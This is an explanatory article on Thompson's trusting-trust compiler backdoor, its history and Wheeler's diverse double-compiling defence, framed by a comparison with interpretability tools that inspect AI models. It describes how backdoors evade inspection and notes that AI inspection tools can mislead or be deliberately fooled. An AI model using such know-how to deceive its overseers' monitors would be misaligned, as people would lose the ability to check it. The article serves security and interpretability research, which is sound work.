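# Trusting-trust attacks, diverse double-compiling and the verification of AI inspection tools

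## Compilers, executables and the tools that look inside AI models

A trusting-trust attack is a backdoor in a compiler, a program that turns human-readable code into a form a computer can run. The compiler reinserts the backdoor whenever it compiles itself, and its human-readable code shows no sign of it. Paul Karger and Roger Schell published the idea in a 1974 security study of the Multics operating system. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it widely known in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). David Wheeler's *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009) showed how to detect the attack. An examiner rebuilds the suspect compiler by way of a second, unrelated compiler and compares the result with the original, bit for bit.

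Researchers who study AI models face a problem that looks similar. They cannot read a large neural network directly, so they examine it with other programs. Many of those programs are trained on the model they examine, and a language model often puts their findings into words. How similar the two problems are, and whether a remedy like Wheeler's would work for AI models, depends on some basic facts about compilers and neural networks.

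### Source code, executable, compiler

The project behind the programming language Go gives newcomers this small program to check that their installation works:

```
package main

import "fmt"

func main() {
    fmt.Printf("hello, world\n")
}
```

This is source code, the human-readable text of a program. Even a reader who doesn't know Go can guess that it prints the words "hello, world" (the "\n" starts a new line). A processor can't run this text directly. It carries out numerical instructions specific to its type of processor, and a file of those instructions is called an executable. A compiler translates source code into an executable. From the same five lines, the Go compiler can make one executable for the ARM chips in most phones and a very different one for an IBM mainframe.

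Compiling a program tends to remove much of what helps a human reader, such as comments and variable names, and the resulting executable can run to millions of instructions. Wheeler judges repeated close review of an industrial compiler's executable to be impractical. People who want to know what a program does therefore read its source code and assume that the executable matches it. In Wheeler's terms, an executable *corresponds* to its source code if running it always produces the behaviour that the source code specifies, as long as the underlying machine works properly. An executable that does not correspond to its source code is "corrupted", whether by accident or by design.

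Recompiling source code and getting the same executable does not prove that the executable corresponds to the source, because a compiler that adds something of its own during translation will add it the second time too. Wheeler calls developers who rely on this obvious check naïve.

### Where a compiler comes from

A compiler is also a program, so an earlier compiler had to translate its source code. Many languages have a self-hosting compiler, which is written in the language it compiles. Thompson's C compiler was self-hosting, and he spoke of "chicken and egg" problems. The Go team faced the same problem when it was about to replace its compiler's C code with Go code, because building Go would then require a working Go compiler. The plan, described in Russ Cox's *Go 1.5 Bootstrap Plan* (2015), was to use the previous version. Go 1.4 still had a compiler written in C, so an ordinary C compiler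 could build it, and Go 1.4 could then build Go 1.5.

In a process called bootstrapping, programmers make a first compiler with whatever tool exists, use it to compile a compiler written in the new language, and then build each later version with an earlier one. Under the minimum versions listed in the Go project's installation guide, someone who wants Go 1.25 without starting from a ready-made Go executable can use a C compiler to build Go 1.4, then build 1.17, 1.20, 1.22 and 1.25 in turn, each with the version before it. Hardly anyone does this. In the guide, the standard advice for most users is to download a finished executable, and the first option for those who want to build Go themselves is also to start from a recent executable.

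The C compiler also had ancestors, which Dennis Ritchie traces in *The Development of the C Language* (1993). C grew out of an earlier language, B. Thompson wrote the first B compiler in TMG, a language for writing compilers that his colleague Doug McIlroy had brought to their machine. Once that compiler worked, he rewrote it in B. The machine had so little memory that each addition to the language made the compiler bigger until it barely fitted, and rewriting the compiler to use the new feature made it smaller again. Ritchie later extended B and rewrote its compiler, and the language became C. Before the machine had an editor or an assembler (a simple translator for machine-level code), Thompson prepared his programs on a different computer and the group carried them across on paper tape.

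An executable can be affected by every compiler in the chain that led to it, but the current source code shows only the latest step. Compiler authors customarily check their work with the bootstrap test. They build the new compiler with an old one, use the result to compile the same source code, and then use that second result to compile it again. The last two executables should be identical. A difference means there is an error somewhere, and the test catches many honest mistakes. However, Wheeler, drawing on work by Goerigk, points out that a faulty compiler can pass, since the test exercises only the language features that the compiler itself uses. A sabotaged compiler can also pass if it reproduces the sabotage faithfully each time.

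### Backdoors and Trojan horses

A backdoor, called a "trap door" in older literature, is a hidden way past a program's checks. The standard example is a login program that accepts every user's proper password and also one secret password known to an intruder. The program works normally until somebody types the secret password, and a tester who does not know it has almost no chance of typing it. Wheeler defines a Trojan horse as software that appears to do something the user wants while making unauthorised access easier. The altered login program is a Trojan horse, and the secret password is its backdoor.

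If the intruder has left the extra password in the login program's source code, a careful reader can find it. Thompson's idea was to have the compiler insert the password when it compiles the login program, and to have it add the code that does this to every new version of the compiler it compiles. He could then delete every trace from the source code of both programs.

### What a neural network is made of

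A neural network also runs on a computer, but its behaviour comes mostly from a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model processes a sentence by turning the words into numbers and passing those numbers through a series of layers. Each layer combines the incoming numbers with its weights, mainly by multiplying and adding, and passes on the intermediate results, called activations. The weights stay fixed after training, but the model computes new activations for each input.

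Training, rather than a person, sets the weights. It starts from more or less random values and adjusts them over a vast number of examples so that the output comes closer to what the developers want. The developers write readable source code for this procedure, but that code describes how to adjust the weights, not what the finished network will do with a question about medicine or a request for help with a crime. Lee Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) write more broadly in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that humans do not design the capabilities of these systems, and that developers in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms behind them.

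Chris Olah's informal 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* compares a network's weights to an executable and its activations to the contents of a computer's memory while a program runs. The comparison helps explain why looking at the weights alone is of so little use. Olah notes that a line of code such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight specifies how strongly one activation affects another, so a reader cannot interpret it without knowing what those activations represent. People who reverse engineer ordinary executables also lack variable names, but an ordinary program's memory is mostly divided into units that each hold one thing. In a neural network the natural unit would be the neuron, a single position in the list of activations, but many neurons respond to several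 unrelated things. A common hypothesis is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons and spread each concept over many of them.

Another obstacle is that the network may use a method no person would think of. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. People would do such sums with simple carrying. The network instead learned a technique based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. Testing a network on every possible input would not solve the problem, because there are far too many.

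Olah's comparison fails in one important respect, because a trained network never had a readable version of its behaviour to compare its weights with. An executable normally has source code, so an examiner can at least ask whether the two correspond.

### Probes, dictionaries and labels

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what happens inside neural networks. Much of this work studies activations, and two kinds of inspection tool are especially common.

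A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents that a message is rude. She collects several thousand messages, labels each as rude or polite, runs the model on all of them and saves the activations from one layer. Then she trains the probe to predict her labels from the saved activations. If it also succeeds on messages it wasn't trained on, the activations carry information about rudeness. The probe cannot show whether the model uses that information. It is also limited to properties that somebody thought of beforehand and could define well enough to label examples.

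A dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, is a second neural network, usually a very simple one, that needs no such list of properties. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a large stock. Each pattern is called a "direction", and each entry in the stock is called a "latent". In the standard arrangement, as in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), researchers freeze the model, run a large body of text through it and train the dictionary on the resulting activations. They hope that each latent will stand for one concept, so that the few active at any moment would amount to a list of the concepts the model is processing.

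Training produces latents without labels. To label one, a researcher gathers the passages of text on which it is most active, looks for what they have in common and writes a short description. A researcher can do this for one or two latents in an afternoon, but a dictionary for OpenAI's GPT-4 had 16 million, and at anything near that scale a language model has to do the labelling.

A label can fit every example used to write it and still be wrong. If the twenty passages at the top of the list all describe storms at sea, the latent might respond to storms at sea, to danger in general, or to an old-fashioned prose style common in sea stories. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies by Salima Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), treats every such description as a hypothesis. It counts a label that rests only on selected examples as weak evidence.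 The evidence is better if the label predicts where the latent will and will not be active in unseen text, and better still if the label holds up against near misses, such as calm seas and storms on land.

### Who checks the tools

Someone who distrusts an executable can open it with a disassembler, which translates its numerical instructions into a readable form, or run it under a debugger, which pauses the program and displays its memory. Both tools are themselves executables produced by a compiler. Wheeler reports that Thompson's demonstration also subverted the disassembler, so an inspector who checked the executable as well as the source code would have seen a harmless listing. Someone who inspects a neural network is in a comparable position. She sees the output of a probe, or a latent with a label written by a language model, rather than the concepts in the activations themselves.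 Inspectors in both fields know what they are inspecting only through tools, which raises the question of why those tools should be trusted. Another tool could check the first, but the same question would apply to it. Wheeler concedes that once code is running, some programs have to be trusted.

Thompson sabotaged his compiler on purpose, but a tool for inspecting AI models can mislead without anyone intending it to. Thompson himself called an accidental mistranslation a "bug" and a deliberate one a "Trojan horse". Sharkey and colleagues recount an experiment by Bolukbasi and colleagues in which people described what particular directions in the activations of BERT, a Google language model, stood for. Their answers changed dramatically depending on which collection of text the examples came from. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a finding that, in several settings, dictionaries for networks with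 randomised weights got interpretability scores similar to those of dictionaries for trained networks. A good interpretability score therefore does not necessarily mean that a dictionary has found anything the model learned.

A check is less reliable when someone is trying to defeat it. Wheeler observes that an attacker can run the available detection tools on malicious code repeatedly, revising it until none of them flags it. Nobody adjusts an accidental fault in this way, so ordinary testing is more likely to expose it, provided that someone thinks of the right test. Inspection tools for AI can also be deliberately deceived. Sharkey and colleagues note that someone can build a network so that a widespread technique for picturing what a component responds to produces a misleading image.

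## How Thompson's compiler backdoor survives recompilation

Thompson took the idea for his backdoor from Karger and Schell's report of June 1974, an evaluation of Multics for the US Air Force. They considered an intruder who hides a backdoor in one of the system's executables, but would normally lose it when the owners recompiled the system from source code. Their solution, which Juan Tapiador quotes in *The origins of the trusting trust attack* (2022), was to put another backdoor in the compiler. Multics programmers had written most of the system's privileged core in the language PL/I. A sabotaged PL/I compiler could check whether it was compiling part of that core and, if so, reinsert the backdoor. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could preserve its own sabotage when somebody recompiled it. Karger and Schell thought such a backdoor more complex than other kinds but, in a phrase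 Wheeler quotes, "quite practical to implement".

Thompson gave his lecture in October 1983, and *Communications of the ACM* printed it in August 1984. By then he could no longer find the Air Force report, so his references list it only as an "Unknown Air Force Document". His working code was about eight years older than the lecture. Cox (2023), in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler*, dates it to between June 1974 and June 1975, because the code cannot work on the version of Unix released in June 1974 and the surviving files are timestamped 19 June 1975.

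### A program that prints itself

Thompson explains the attack in three stages, starting with a puzzle from his college days, which was to write the shortest program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. The difficulty is that a program containing its own text seems to need a copy of that copy, and so on for ever. An instruction in English shows the way out:

> Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following text twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

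Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the instruction itself. They copy the words in quotation marks twice, first without the quotation marks to produce the first half of the result, and then with them to produce the second half.

Thompson's program in C works the same way. It begins with a list of characters that spells out the rest of the program. When it runs, it prints this list as numbers, which recreates the list, and then prints it again as text, which recreates the rest. He points out that the output differs slightly from the original, but is itself a program that reproduces itself exactly.

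Thompson's attack needed two properties of self-reproducing programs. Another program can easily write them, and they can carry any amount of extra material, which they copy along with the rest of their code. In his example, the extra material is a harmless comment.

### How the compiler learns a character

The second stage concerns how ordinary compilers handle characters with no visible form, which C programmers write as a backslash and a letter, such as "\n" for a new line. A computer stores every character as a number, so the compiler must replace "\n" with the right number. Thompson's simplified extract from the C compiler's source code doesn't contain that number. The extract amounts to a rule that if the letter after the backslash is n, the result is '\n'. The rule works, despite looking circular, because the compiler that translates it already has the number in its executable.

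Thompson then supposes that he wants to add "\v", for the vertical tab. The obvious new line is:

```
if(c == 'v') return('\v');
```

The existing compiler rejects this, because '\v' is not yet legal C. Thompson therefore looks up the vertical tab in a table of character codes, finds that it is decimal 11, and writes this instead:

```
if(c == 'v') return(11);
```

The old compiler accepts that line. Thompson installs the resulting executable as the official compiler, changes the source code back to the '\v' version and compiles again, this time successfully. From then on, every new compiler gets the number 11 from the executable that built it, and the number appears nowhere in the current source code. He wrote that this was as close to a "learning" program as he had seen.

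This example is harmless, and the compiler handles "\v" correctly. It shows that one compiler executable can pass on to the next information that isn't in the source code, and a backdoor can be passed on the same way.

### Two Trojan horses and three compilations

In the third stage, Thompson adds two Trojan horses to the compiler. One inserts the secret password whenever the compiler compiles the Unix login program, which would let Thompson log in as any user. On its own, this Trojan horse would not go undetected for long, because even a casual reader of the compiler's source code would become suspicious.

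The other Trojan horse checks whether the compiler is translating a compiler. If so, it inserts a self-reproducing program, like the one in the first stage, that carries the code for both Trojan horses. Thompson compiles the altered source once, installs the result and deletes both Trojan horses from the source.

Cox repeated the procedure with Thompson's own code on a simulated 1970s Unix system. The table shows the attack at each of three compilations, with the file sizes from his run.

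| Compilation | What the source code contains | Compiler used | What the new executable does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Altered compiler source | Both Trojan horses, in plain view | Clean compiler | Compiles programs and inserts both Trojan horses (12,918 bytes) |
| 2. Restored compiler source | An ordinary compiler, with no trace of either | Executable from compilation 1 | Compiles programs and still inserts both Trojan horses (12,918 bytes; a clean build has 10,724) |
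| 3. Original login source | An ordinary login program | Executable from compilation 2 | Accepts users' passwords and also "codenih" |

After the first compilation, the source code and the executable both contain the sabotage, so a reviewer could still find it by reading the source code. The two stop matching at the second compilation, when the sabotaged compiler turns harmless source code into a harmful executable. Repeating that compilation does not remove the sabotage, because each sabotaged compiler produces another.

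The executables from Cox's first two compilations differed in six bytes, because the compiler had stored the name of the source file in the executable and he had given the altered file a different name. After one more round the executables were identical. He then installed the sabotaged compiler, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source code, and logged in to the administrator's account with the password "codenih".

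### Thompson's 99 lines

Thompson said at a conference in March 2023 that he had been waiting since the lecture for someone to ask for the code. Cox watched the recording that September, asked, and received it. The code consists of 99 lines of C and a 20-line script that prepares them. The backdoor works on plain text, at the point where the compiler reads in each line of a source file. Cox had expected it to work on some complicated representation deep inside the compiler.

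The backdoor code, which Cox published in full, compares every incoming line with `namep = crypt(pwbuf);`, the line in the login program that encrypts the user's typed password. If they match, it appends code to the line, and the rest of the compiler translates the addition like any other source code. It identifies the compiler's own source file by looking for three lines in a fixed order, keeping count of those it has found, because some of them are common enough to occur in other programs. It then adds calls to its own functions and, at the end of the file, a complete copy of itself.

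The C compiler had an option that printed the source text after this early processing instead of compiling it. Thompson's code does nothing when someone selects that option, because the printed text would otherwise show the added lines.

Cox also wrote a version of the backdoor for the current Go compiler. A program that should print "hello, world" prints "backdoored!" instead, and this continues after he removes his changes from the compiler's source code and rebuilds it.

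### The trial at Bell Labs

Thompson tried the backdoor on colleagues at Bell Labs, but accounts differ on who they were. Tapiador names the Unix Support Group, as does CNCF's *"Unix Support Group" event*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of software attacks. The entry relies on secondary sources. After comparing many versions of the story, Cox concluded that it was PWB, the Programmer's Workbench group, and several people who were at Bell Labs agree. In *Thompson trojan put into practice*, a discussion on a Unix history mailing list, McIlroy (2021) recalled that someone at PWB noticed an experimental compiler on the research group's machine and copied it.

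Accounts also conflict on whether PWB noticed the backdoor. Wheeler states in his dissertation that nobody ever detected it. The earliest first-hand accounts are two messages from November 1982, which Plotnick (1983) reposted to another discussion group in *Need trojan horse info*. In one, Dennis Ritchie writes that the backdoor lasted several months on another system at the Labs, until someone copied in the compiler's executable from elsewhere. He does not say whether anyone had discovered it.

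The other message is from John Mashey, who used one of the PWB systems. An executable normally contains a list of the names of its functions, and Mashey says his group did find a name in the compiler's list that appeared nowhere in its source code. He thought they would never have found it if Thompson had not put the extra code in its own function. He also doubted that anyone would have known what had happened if Thompson had not left his files on the research machine. Mashey adds that PWB always took a ready-made executable along with the source code, which helped the trap. They did this because the compiler was changing so fast that an old version could seldom compile the latest source code.

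Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, remembers a different clue, that the compiler grew by one byte when PWB recompiled it and by another byte the next time. He wrote that the group "played with it" until the self-reproduction broke, and that he was not sure they ever realised what was going on. The extra byte was his own mistake. He told Cox that the code added an unneeded zero to a piece of stored text at each generation. Cox points out that Unix at the time rounded executables up to an even number of bytes, so the file must have grown by two bytes every second time. The copy Thompson kept does not have the fault.

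Linderman (2021) recalled in *Thompson trojan put into practice* that the extra byte may have led Larry Wehr to run nm, which lists the names in an executable, and that Wehr found a reference to a function missing from the source code.

The claim that the backdoor was "never detected" is therefore too strong. Mashey belonged to the group that received the compiler and wrote within about seven years of the trial, whereas Thompson could only guess at what PWB had understood. PWB probably noticed an anomaly, traced it to unexplained code and learned the full story only with the help of Thompson's files. Wheeler has since corrected his claim on *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, where he accepts that the backdoor failed because of the bug but says he has no evidence that anyone recognised it as an attack.

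Ritchie promised in 1982 that no distributed version of Unix had ever contained the sabotaged compiler, though he admitted to "considerable temptation" because the National Security Agency was acquiring the system at the time. According to a later rumour, the backdoor escaped to the company BBN, where somebody logged in over the network as "kt". Thompson told Cox this could not have happened. The story also conflicts with the code, which adds a password to existing accounts and does not create new ones.

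### The report of a corrupted disassembler

Wheeler gives no source for his report that Thompson also subverted the disassembler, and in two other places in the dissertation he names the symbolic debugger instead. Bruce Schneier repeats the claim about the disassembler in *Countering "Trusting Trust"* (2006), an article about Wheeler's earlier paper, and adds that the victims noticed nothing even when they used the disassembler.

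The first-hand evidence does not support this. In his lecture, Thompson describes changing only the login program and the compiler. He says he could have chosen any program that handles other programs, such as an assembler, but he does not claim to have done so. Ritchie's 1982 description and the surviving code have the same two targets. If Mashey and Linderman remember correctly, PWB found the unexplained name by listing the names in the executable, so at least one inspection tool worked properly. The surviving code puts its additions in separate functions, which would appear in such a list.

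Thompson did not save the version with the growing string, so the compiler PWB received may also have differed in other ways. A corrupted disassembler remains possible, but Wheeler's statement is weak evidence for it. The documented attempt to mislead an inspector is a more modest check that keeps the backdoor inactive when someone asks to see the processed source text.

Thompson could also have corrupted a disassembler by adding a third pattern to the compiler that matched the disassembler's source code and inserted instructions to leave the backdoor out of the listing. Course notes from NYU correctly state that whether disassembly would reveal the attack depends on whether somebody has also tampered with the disassembler.

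### Triggers, payloads and fragility

Wheeler calls the condition that sets off the hidden code a trigger, and what the code then does a payload. In Thompson's compiler, one trigger is the line that encrypts the password, and its payload is the extra password. The other trigger is the set of three lines from the compiler's source file, and its payload is a new copy of the whole backdoor. A trusting-trust attack needs at least these two pairs, because the attacker gains nothing without the first and the attack ends at the next rebuild without the second. The attack also depends on the victims not discovering it.

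Both triggers can fail, a weakness Wheeler calls fragility. He lists three kinds of failure: a trigger may fire when the attacker does not want it to, which risks exposure; it may not fire when it should; or the payload may be faulty, as the growing string at PWB was. Thompson's login trigger depends on an exact match of 21 characters. If a programmer had renamed the variable `namep` or put an extra space in that line, the next login program would have compiled without the backdoor. A similar edit to the compiler's source code would have stopped the backdoor from reproducing.

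Relying on such accidents would be unwise. Wheeler argues that an attacker can include many narrow triggers aimed at different parts of the compiler and at different target programs. If some stop working, the attacker can use the others to get back in and plant new ones. A malfunction may not reveal the attack, because programmers often assume that odd behaviour is an ordinary compiler defect and change their own code to avoid it. But each additional trigger makes discovery more likely, and Wheeler expects attackers to limit both the number of triggers and the number of compilers they attack.

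### Why the usual checks fail

Reading the source code doesn't reveal the backdoor because, after the second compilation, the source no longer contains it. Thompson concluded that no amount of source-level checking protects people who use untrusted code. An attacker doesn't even need secret access to the compiler's executable. Wheeler points out that the attacker could add the malicious code to the published source of one version and remove it from the next, and anyone who had compiled the earlier version would keep the backdoor.

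If somebody swaps a finished executable for a malicious one, recompiling from source code will usually reveal the difference or remove the problem. This fails against Thompson's backdoor because the sabotaged compiler does the rebuilding. An organisation that accepts only source code and compiles everything itself still relies on the compiler it already has. Programs written in interpreted languages can be exposed too, because the interpreter that runs their source code directly ultimately depends on an executable, which somebody could have corrupted in the same way.

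A sabotaged compiler can pass even the compiler bootstrap test, which requires the results of two successive compilations to match exactly. In Cox's run, once the stored file name no longer differed, the sabotaged compiler reproduced itself bit for bit, as a healthy compiler should. The version at PWB would probably have failed the test because a mistake by Thompson made the stored text grow at each generation, but correcting that mistake would have been enough to pass.

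**Ordinary testing** compares a program's results with the expected ones for a limited set of inputs. Thompson's compiler translates nearly every program correctly, so even thousands of test programs would reveal nothing unless they included the login program or the compiler. Testing the finished login program is just as hard, because even a tester who knew that the secret password had seven lower-case letters would face about eight billion possibilities. Wheeler also considers automatically generating random test programs, compiling them with two different compilers and comparing how the results behave. This can uncover accidental errors, but he thinks it is extremely unlikely to uncover sabotage.

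**Comparing the executable with the source code** would in principle expose the backdoor. Doing this by hand is impractical, and Wheeler thinks it is difficult to automate because modern compilers heavily rearrange programs to make them faster. A tool that could follow those changes would be about as complex as a compiler. Another option is to compile the source code with a second compiler and check whether the two executables do the same thing. But different compilers normally produce different instructions, and no general procedure can decide whether two arbitrary executables are equivalent. Diverse double-compiling also uses a second compiler, but arranges the steps so that a bit-for-bit comparison is enough.

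Thompson also warned that a backdoor becomes harder to detect the lower it sits in the system. He thought a well-installed backdoor in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be almost impossible to find.

### Induc, XcodeGhost and other attacks on developers' tools

Wheeler's dissertation explains that someone might go to this trouble because a backdoor in a widely used compiler could give an attacker access to every system built with it, including systems whose owners check all their source code. One knowledgeable person could write the necessary code, as Thompson did in 99 lines, but getting access to the compiler's executable is usually harder. Cox doubts that criminals need anything so elaborate, because there are far easier attacks. Most people run programs without ever seeing the source code, and almost nobody checks that a distributed executable matches its source,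 even when both are available.

Attackers have nevertheless targeted compilers and the tools around them. Induc, a virus discovered in 2009, attacked installations of the compiler for the Delphi programming language. According to Wheeler, it modified the compiler, which then infected every program it compiled. XcodeGhost, discovered in 2015, was a counterfeit version of Xcode, Apple's software for building iPhone and Mac apps. The attackers persuaded developers to use it, and it added malicious code to the apps they built. Wheeler cites the security company FireEye's estimate that it affected more than 4,000 apps, including WeChat and Angry Birds 2.

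Induc, unlike XcodeGhost, reproduced through the compiler. An infected compiler produced infected programs, which could then infect other Delphi installations. XcodeGhost spread because individual developers installed a counterfeit copy of Xcode. The apps they built carried malicious code to users' phones but did not infect other copies of Xcode, so a developer could have removed the code by rebuilding the app with the genuine Xcode. Both attacks added code that a review of the programs' source would have missed. Induc spread from a compiler to a program and then to someone else's compiler, while Thompson's backdoor passed from one version of a compiler to the next whenever the compiler compiled its own source.

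Wheeler's page lists similar cases. In Operation ShadowHammer, which the security company Kaspersky disclosed in 2019, attackers changed one line in the programming software of at least three games companies so that it built a tampered library into their products instead of a genuine Microsoft one. Octopus Scanner, described in 2020, inserted backdoors into projects made with the NetBeans programming software. Like Induc, it used the build process to copy itself, spreading through the files those projects produced.

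Wheeler heard the story closest to Thompson's only after finishing his dissertation. Mike Stute, answering an online question about programmers' worst nightmares, described a program in which code he had removed kept reappearing, including hidden messages to its users. After 15 days he traced the problem to the compiler. He and his colleagues rebuilt the compiler from source code, but the problem came back, because a former graduate student had altered the compiler so that it also sabotaged any new compiler built with it. They also found that it added a secret administrator password whenever it compiled the login program, on a computer that outsiders could reach by modem. The story includes both of Thompson's Trojan horses and a malicious author, but Stute's recollection is the only evidence for it.

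## How diverse double-compiling works and what it proves

Anyone who distrusts a compiler can rebuild it from source code with another one, but the new executable will normally differ from the old one even if both compilers are sound. In 1998, Henry Spencer described a way around this problem in an online posting a few sentences long. He got the idea from an exercise by McKeeman and colleagues for finding compiler defects. He never pursued it and, according to Wheeler, eventually forgot about it. Wheeler named the technique diverse double-compiling (DDC) and gave the first detailed account of it in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a December 2005 conference paper. Like Spencer's posting, the paper covered only compilers that are used to compile their own source code. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation drops this restriction and adds a formal proof.

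Draper came close to this technique in 1984, when he suggested removing a Trojan horse by compiling the compiler with a "paraphrase" compiler, a rewritten version of it, and then compiling it again. Wheeler points out that neither Draper nor the writers who developed similar ideas noticed that the final result could match the original executable bit for bit. Without that match, users get a new compiler but learn nothing definite about the old one.

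A match also avoids the question of whether two different executables are equivalent, which no program can always decide. If such a program existed, someone could write two executables that each run it on the pair, then behave differently if the answer is "equivalent" and identically if the answer is "different", so either answer would be wrong.

### The procedure

DDC involves three executables and two sets of source code.

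| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| cA | The compiler under test, as an executable |
| sA | The source code that supposedly belongs to cA |
| cP | The "parent", the executable that supposedly compiled sA to make cA |
| sP | The source code of the parent, often an older version of sA |
| cT | The trusted compiler, a different compiler that can compile sP |

The expression compile(s, c) stands for the executable that compiler c makes from source code s. The supplier's claim is that cA = compile(sA, cP). To test it, the examiner compiles twice:

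```
stage1 = compile(sP, cT)
stage2 = compile(sA, stage1)
```

The examiner then compares stage2 with cA bit for bit. Neither cA nor cP runs during the two compilations, so nothing hidden in them can affect stage2.

Before DDC, Wheeler recommends a regeneration check, in which the examiner repeats the supplier's build to see whether it produces cA again. He compares this to the control in an experiment. The check often fails even when there has been no attack, because many organisations do not record every detail of how they built an executable. If the examiner cannot reproduce cA by repeating the original build, DDC will not reproduce it either. Passing the check, like passing the bootstrap test, does not show that a compiler is free of a trusting-trust attack.

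Many compilers are their own parents, so sP = sA. A supplier may compile a new version twice, the second time with the new version itself, so that the finished compiler benefits from its own latest speed optimizations. When sP = sA, the examiner has only one set of source code to obtain and read, and can do the regeneration check by compiling sA with cA.

The general procedure is needed if the parent differs even slightly from the compiler being tested, perhaps because the supplier used an older version or different settings. It also works for compilers that depend on each other. For example, a Java compiler written in C and a C compiler written in Java might each have built the other. An examiner can break the loop by using a trusted compiler in place of one of them.

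### Why the final files should match

DDC works even if two different compilers produce different executables from the same source. Wheeler has found the belief that they must be identical especially hard to dispel. The trusted compiler may even produce code for a different type of processor. His dissertation gives the example of a short C program that prints the result of 2+2. Two sound C compilers will almost certainly turn it into different executables, but both will print 4.

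A compiler is also a program, and its output is an executable. The parent cP and stage1 both come from sP, but different compilers built them, so they contain different instructions. If both builds were accurate, cP and stage1 do the same job, just as the two small programs both print 4. Given the same input, sA, cP writes cA and stage1 writes stage2, so these two files should be identical.

Suppose that sA is the source code of a compiler for x86 processors, the type in most desktop computers, and that cT produces code for the older Motorola 68000. The stage1 executable will run only on a 68000, but it will produce x86 code because it was compiled from sA, so stage2 can still match cA.

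This reasoning has a limit, which Wheeler illustrates with a program that reads a number and adds one. Every correctly compiled version prints 6 when given 5, but two versions may print different results when given 2,147,483,648, because the C standard does not guarantee that the program's ordinary whole-number type can hold a number that large. DDC only needs the two builds of the parent to agree on one input, the source code sA.

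### A corrupted compiler that passes one test and fails the other

Suppose a compiler can translate "double this number" either by adding the number to itself or by multiplying it by two. Compiler A always uses addition in the programs it produces, and compiler T always uses multiplication. Compiler A is its own parent, so sP = sA. Its source code is clean, but an attacker has replaced its executable with one that contains Thompson's backdoor.

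| Executable | How it was made | Code it produces for other programs | Doubling in its own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| cA, as received | By the attacker | Addition, plus the backdoor | Addition |
| Regeneration check | cA compiles sA | Addition, plus the backdoor | Addition |
| stage1 | cT compiles sA | Addition, no backdoor | Multiplication |
| stage2 | stage1 compiles sA | Addition, no backdoor | Addition |

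The corrupted compiler passes the regeneration check because it puts the backdoor into the copy it makes of itself, so the copy is identical to the original. It fails DDC because stage2 has no backdoor and therefore differs from it. An uncorrupted cA would have been identical to stage2.

The table also shows why the examiner has to compile twice. After one compilation, stage1 works correctly, but it uses multiplication because compiler T built it, so a bit-for-bit comparison with cA would fail even if nobody had tampered with cA. The second compilation removes this difference because stage1 builds stage2 the way compiler A would.

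### Proof 1: a match implies correspondence

Wheeler proves three results in first-order logic, a standard formal language for statements about objects and their properties. The proofs rely mainly on two relations. The relation accurately_translates(c, l, s) holds if compiler c correctly implements language l when it compiles source code s. The relation exactly_correspond(e, s, l) holds if executable e corresponds to source code s, read as language l. Source code sP is written in language lsP, and sA is written in lsA.

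His full formulas also include the machines involved and outside influences such as random numbers. Without those details, proof 1 has these five assumptions:

| | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The trusted compiler translates the parent's source code accurately | accurately_translates(cT, lsP, sP) |
| 2 | If any compiler c translates the parent's source code accurately, the result translates sA accurately | accurately_translates(c, lsP, sP) → accurately_translates(compile(sP, c), lsA, sA) |
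| 3 | Stage1 is the result of compiling sP with cT | stage1 = compile(sP, cT) |
| 4 | An accurate translation gives an executable that corresponds to its source code | accurately_translates(c, l, s) → exactly_correspond(compile(s, c), s, l) |
| 5 | Stage2 is the result of compiling sA with stage1 | stage2 = compile(sA, stage1) |

The goal is to prove that if stage2 = cA, then exactly_correspond(cA, sA, lsA). The argument is short:

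```
accurately_translates(compile(sP, cT), lsA, sA)     from 1 and 2
accurately_translates(stage1, lsA, sA)              using 3
exactly_correspond(compile(sA, stage1), sA, lsA)    using 4
exactly_correspond(stage2, sA, lsA)                 using 5
```

The last line is true of stage2 whether or not cA is honest. If the comparison shows that cA and stage2 are identical, whatever is true of stage2 is also true of cA.

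Assumptions 3, 4 and 5 are definitions, so in practice the proof depends on assumptions 1 and 2. Assumption 1 concerns one translation by the trusted compiler, cT. The language lsP need include only the features that sP uses, so cT does not have to handle the whole of an official language, but it must support any unofficial extensions that sP relies on. Assumption 2 concerns the parent's source code, which a person can read.

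### Proofs 2 and 3: when a match must occur

In proof 2, Wheeler shows that honest compilers must pass the comparison under normal conditions. The formula he proves is cA = stage2. Proof 1 would be of little use if honest compilers usually failed.

He keeps the assumption that cT translates sP accurately, along with the three definitions, and adds five more assumptions:

- The supplier's account of the build is true: cA = compile(sA, cP).
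- The parent is honest: exactly_correspond(cP, sP, lsP).
- The parent's source code is portable and deterministic when it compiles sA. In other words, every correct build of it gives the same output for that input, each time and on every machine involved: portable_and_deterministic(sP, lsP, sA).
- If source code s is portable and deterministic for input i, any two executables that correspond to s give the same output for i: run(e1, i) = run(e2, i).
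- Compiling means running the compiler on the source code and keeping only the executable it produces: compile(s, c) = extract(run(c, s)). The full version also covers settings for the target machine and differences in how computers encode text.

The proof compares the two builds of the parent:

```
exactly_correspond(stage1, sP, lsP)       cT translates sP accurately
exactly_correspond(cP, sP, lsP)           the parent is honest
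run(stage1, sA) = run(cP, sA)             sP is portable and deterministic
stage2 = cA                               both sides, with only the executable kept
```

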